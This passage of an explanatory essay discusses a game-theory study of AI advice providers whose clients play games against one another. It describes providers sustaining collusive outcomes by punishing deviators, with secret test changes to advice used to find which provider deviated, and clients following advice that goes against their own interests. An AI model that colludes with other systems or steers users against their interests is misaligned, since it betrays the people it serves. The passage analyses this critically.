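Size is a disadvantage in that game, but not in every game. In a three-player game that rewards the majority, the provider with more clients earns more per client. In another game, only a group of exactly four can win the prize. A provider that advises four of the ten players averages 12.25 per client, while one that advises five averages about 10 because the fifth client can't join the winning group.

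An analyst could estimate some of these effects from an existing payoff table. If each provider gives all its clients the same strategy, the strategy's payoff to the provider is its average payoff against every provider's strategy, including itself, weighted by market share. The Michigan table includes each agent's results against a copy of itself, so the team would need only the market shares to solve the providers' game, without simulating more negotiations.

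Repeated encounters bring back the problem of multiple equilibria. Shaki and colleagues prove that patient providers can approximately sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to. They do this by punishing any provider that deviates, but clients don't know who advised the other side, so the providers must first work out which of them deviated. In the proof, providers take turns being inspected, and the inspected provider secretly makes occasional test changes to its advice. The others know its share, so they know the largest change in overall behaviour it could cause alone. A larger change shows that another provider deviated, which clears the inspected one. If there are too many changes but none is that large, the others punish the inspected provider.

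The theory depends on clients following advice that may be against their interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a client of the large provider who ignored its advice and defected would average −0.4 instead of −2.3. Shaki and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people often follow AI advice, including a study in which participants agreed with wrong answers from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. But those participants may not have noticed the mistakes, whereas a client who compares payoffs would see a reason to ignore the advice. A software agent that carries out its instructions fits the assumption better.
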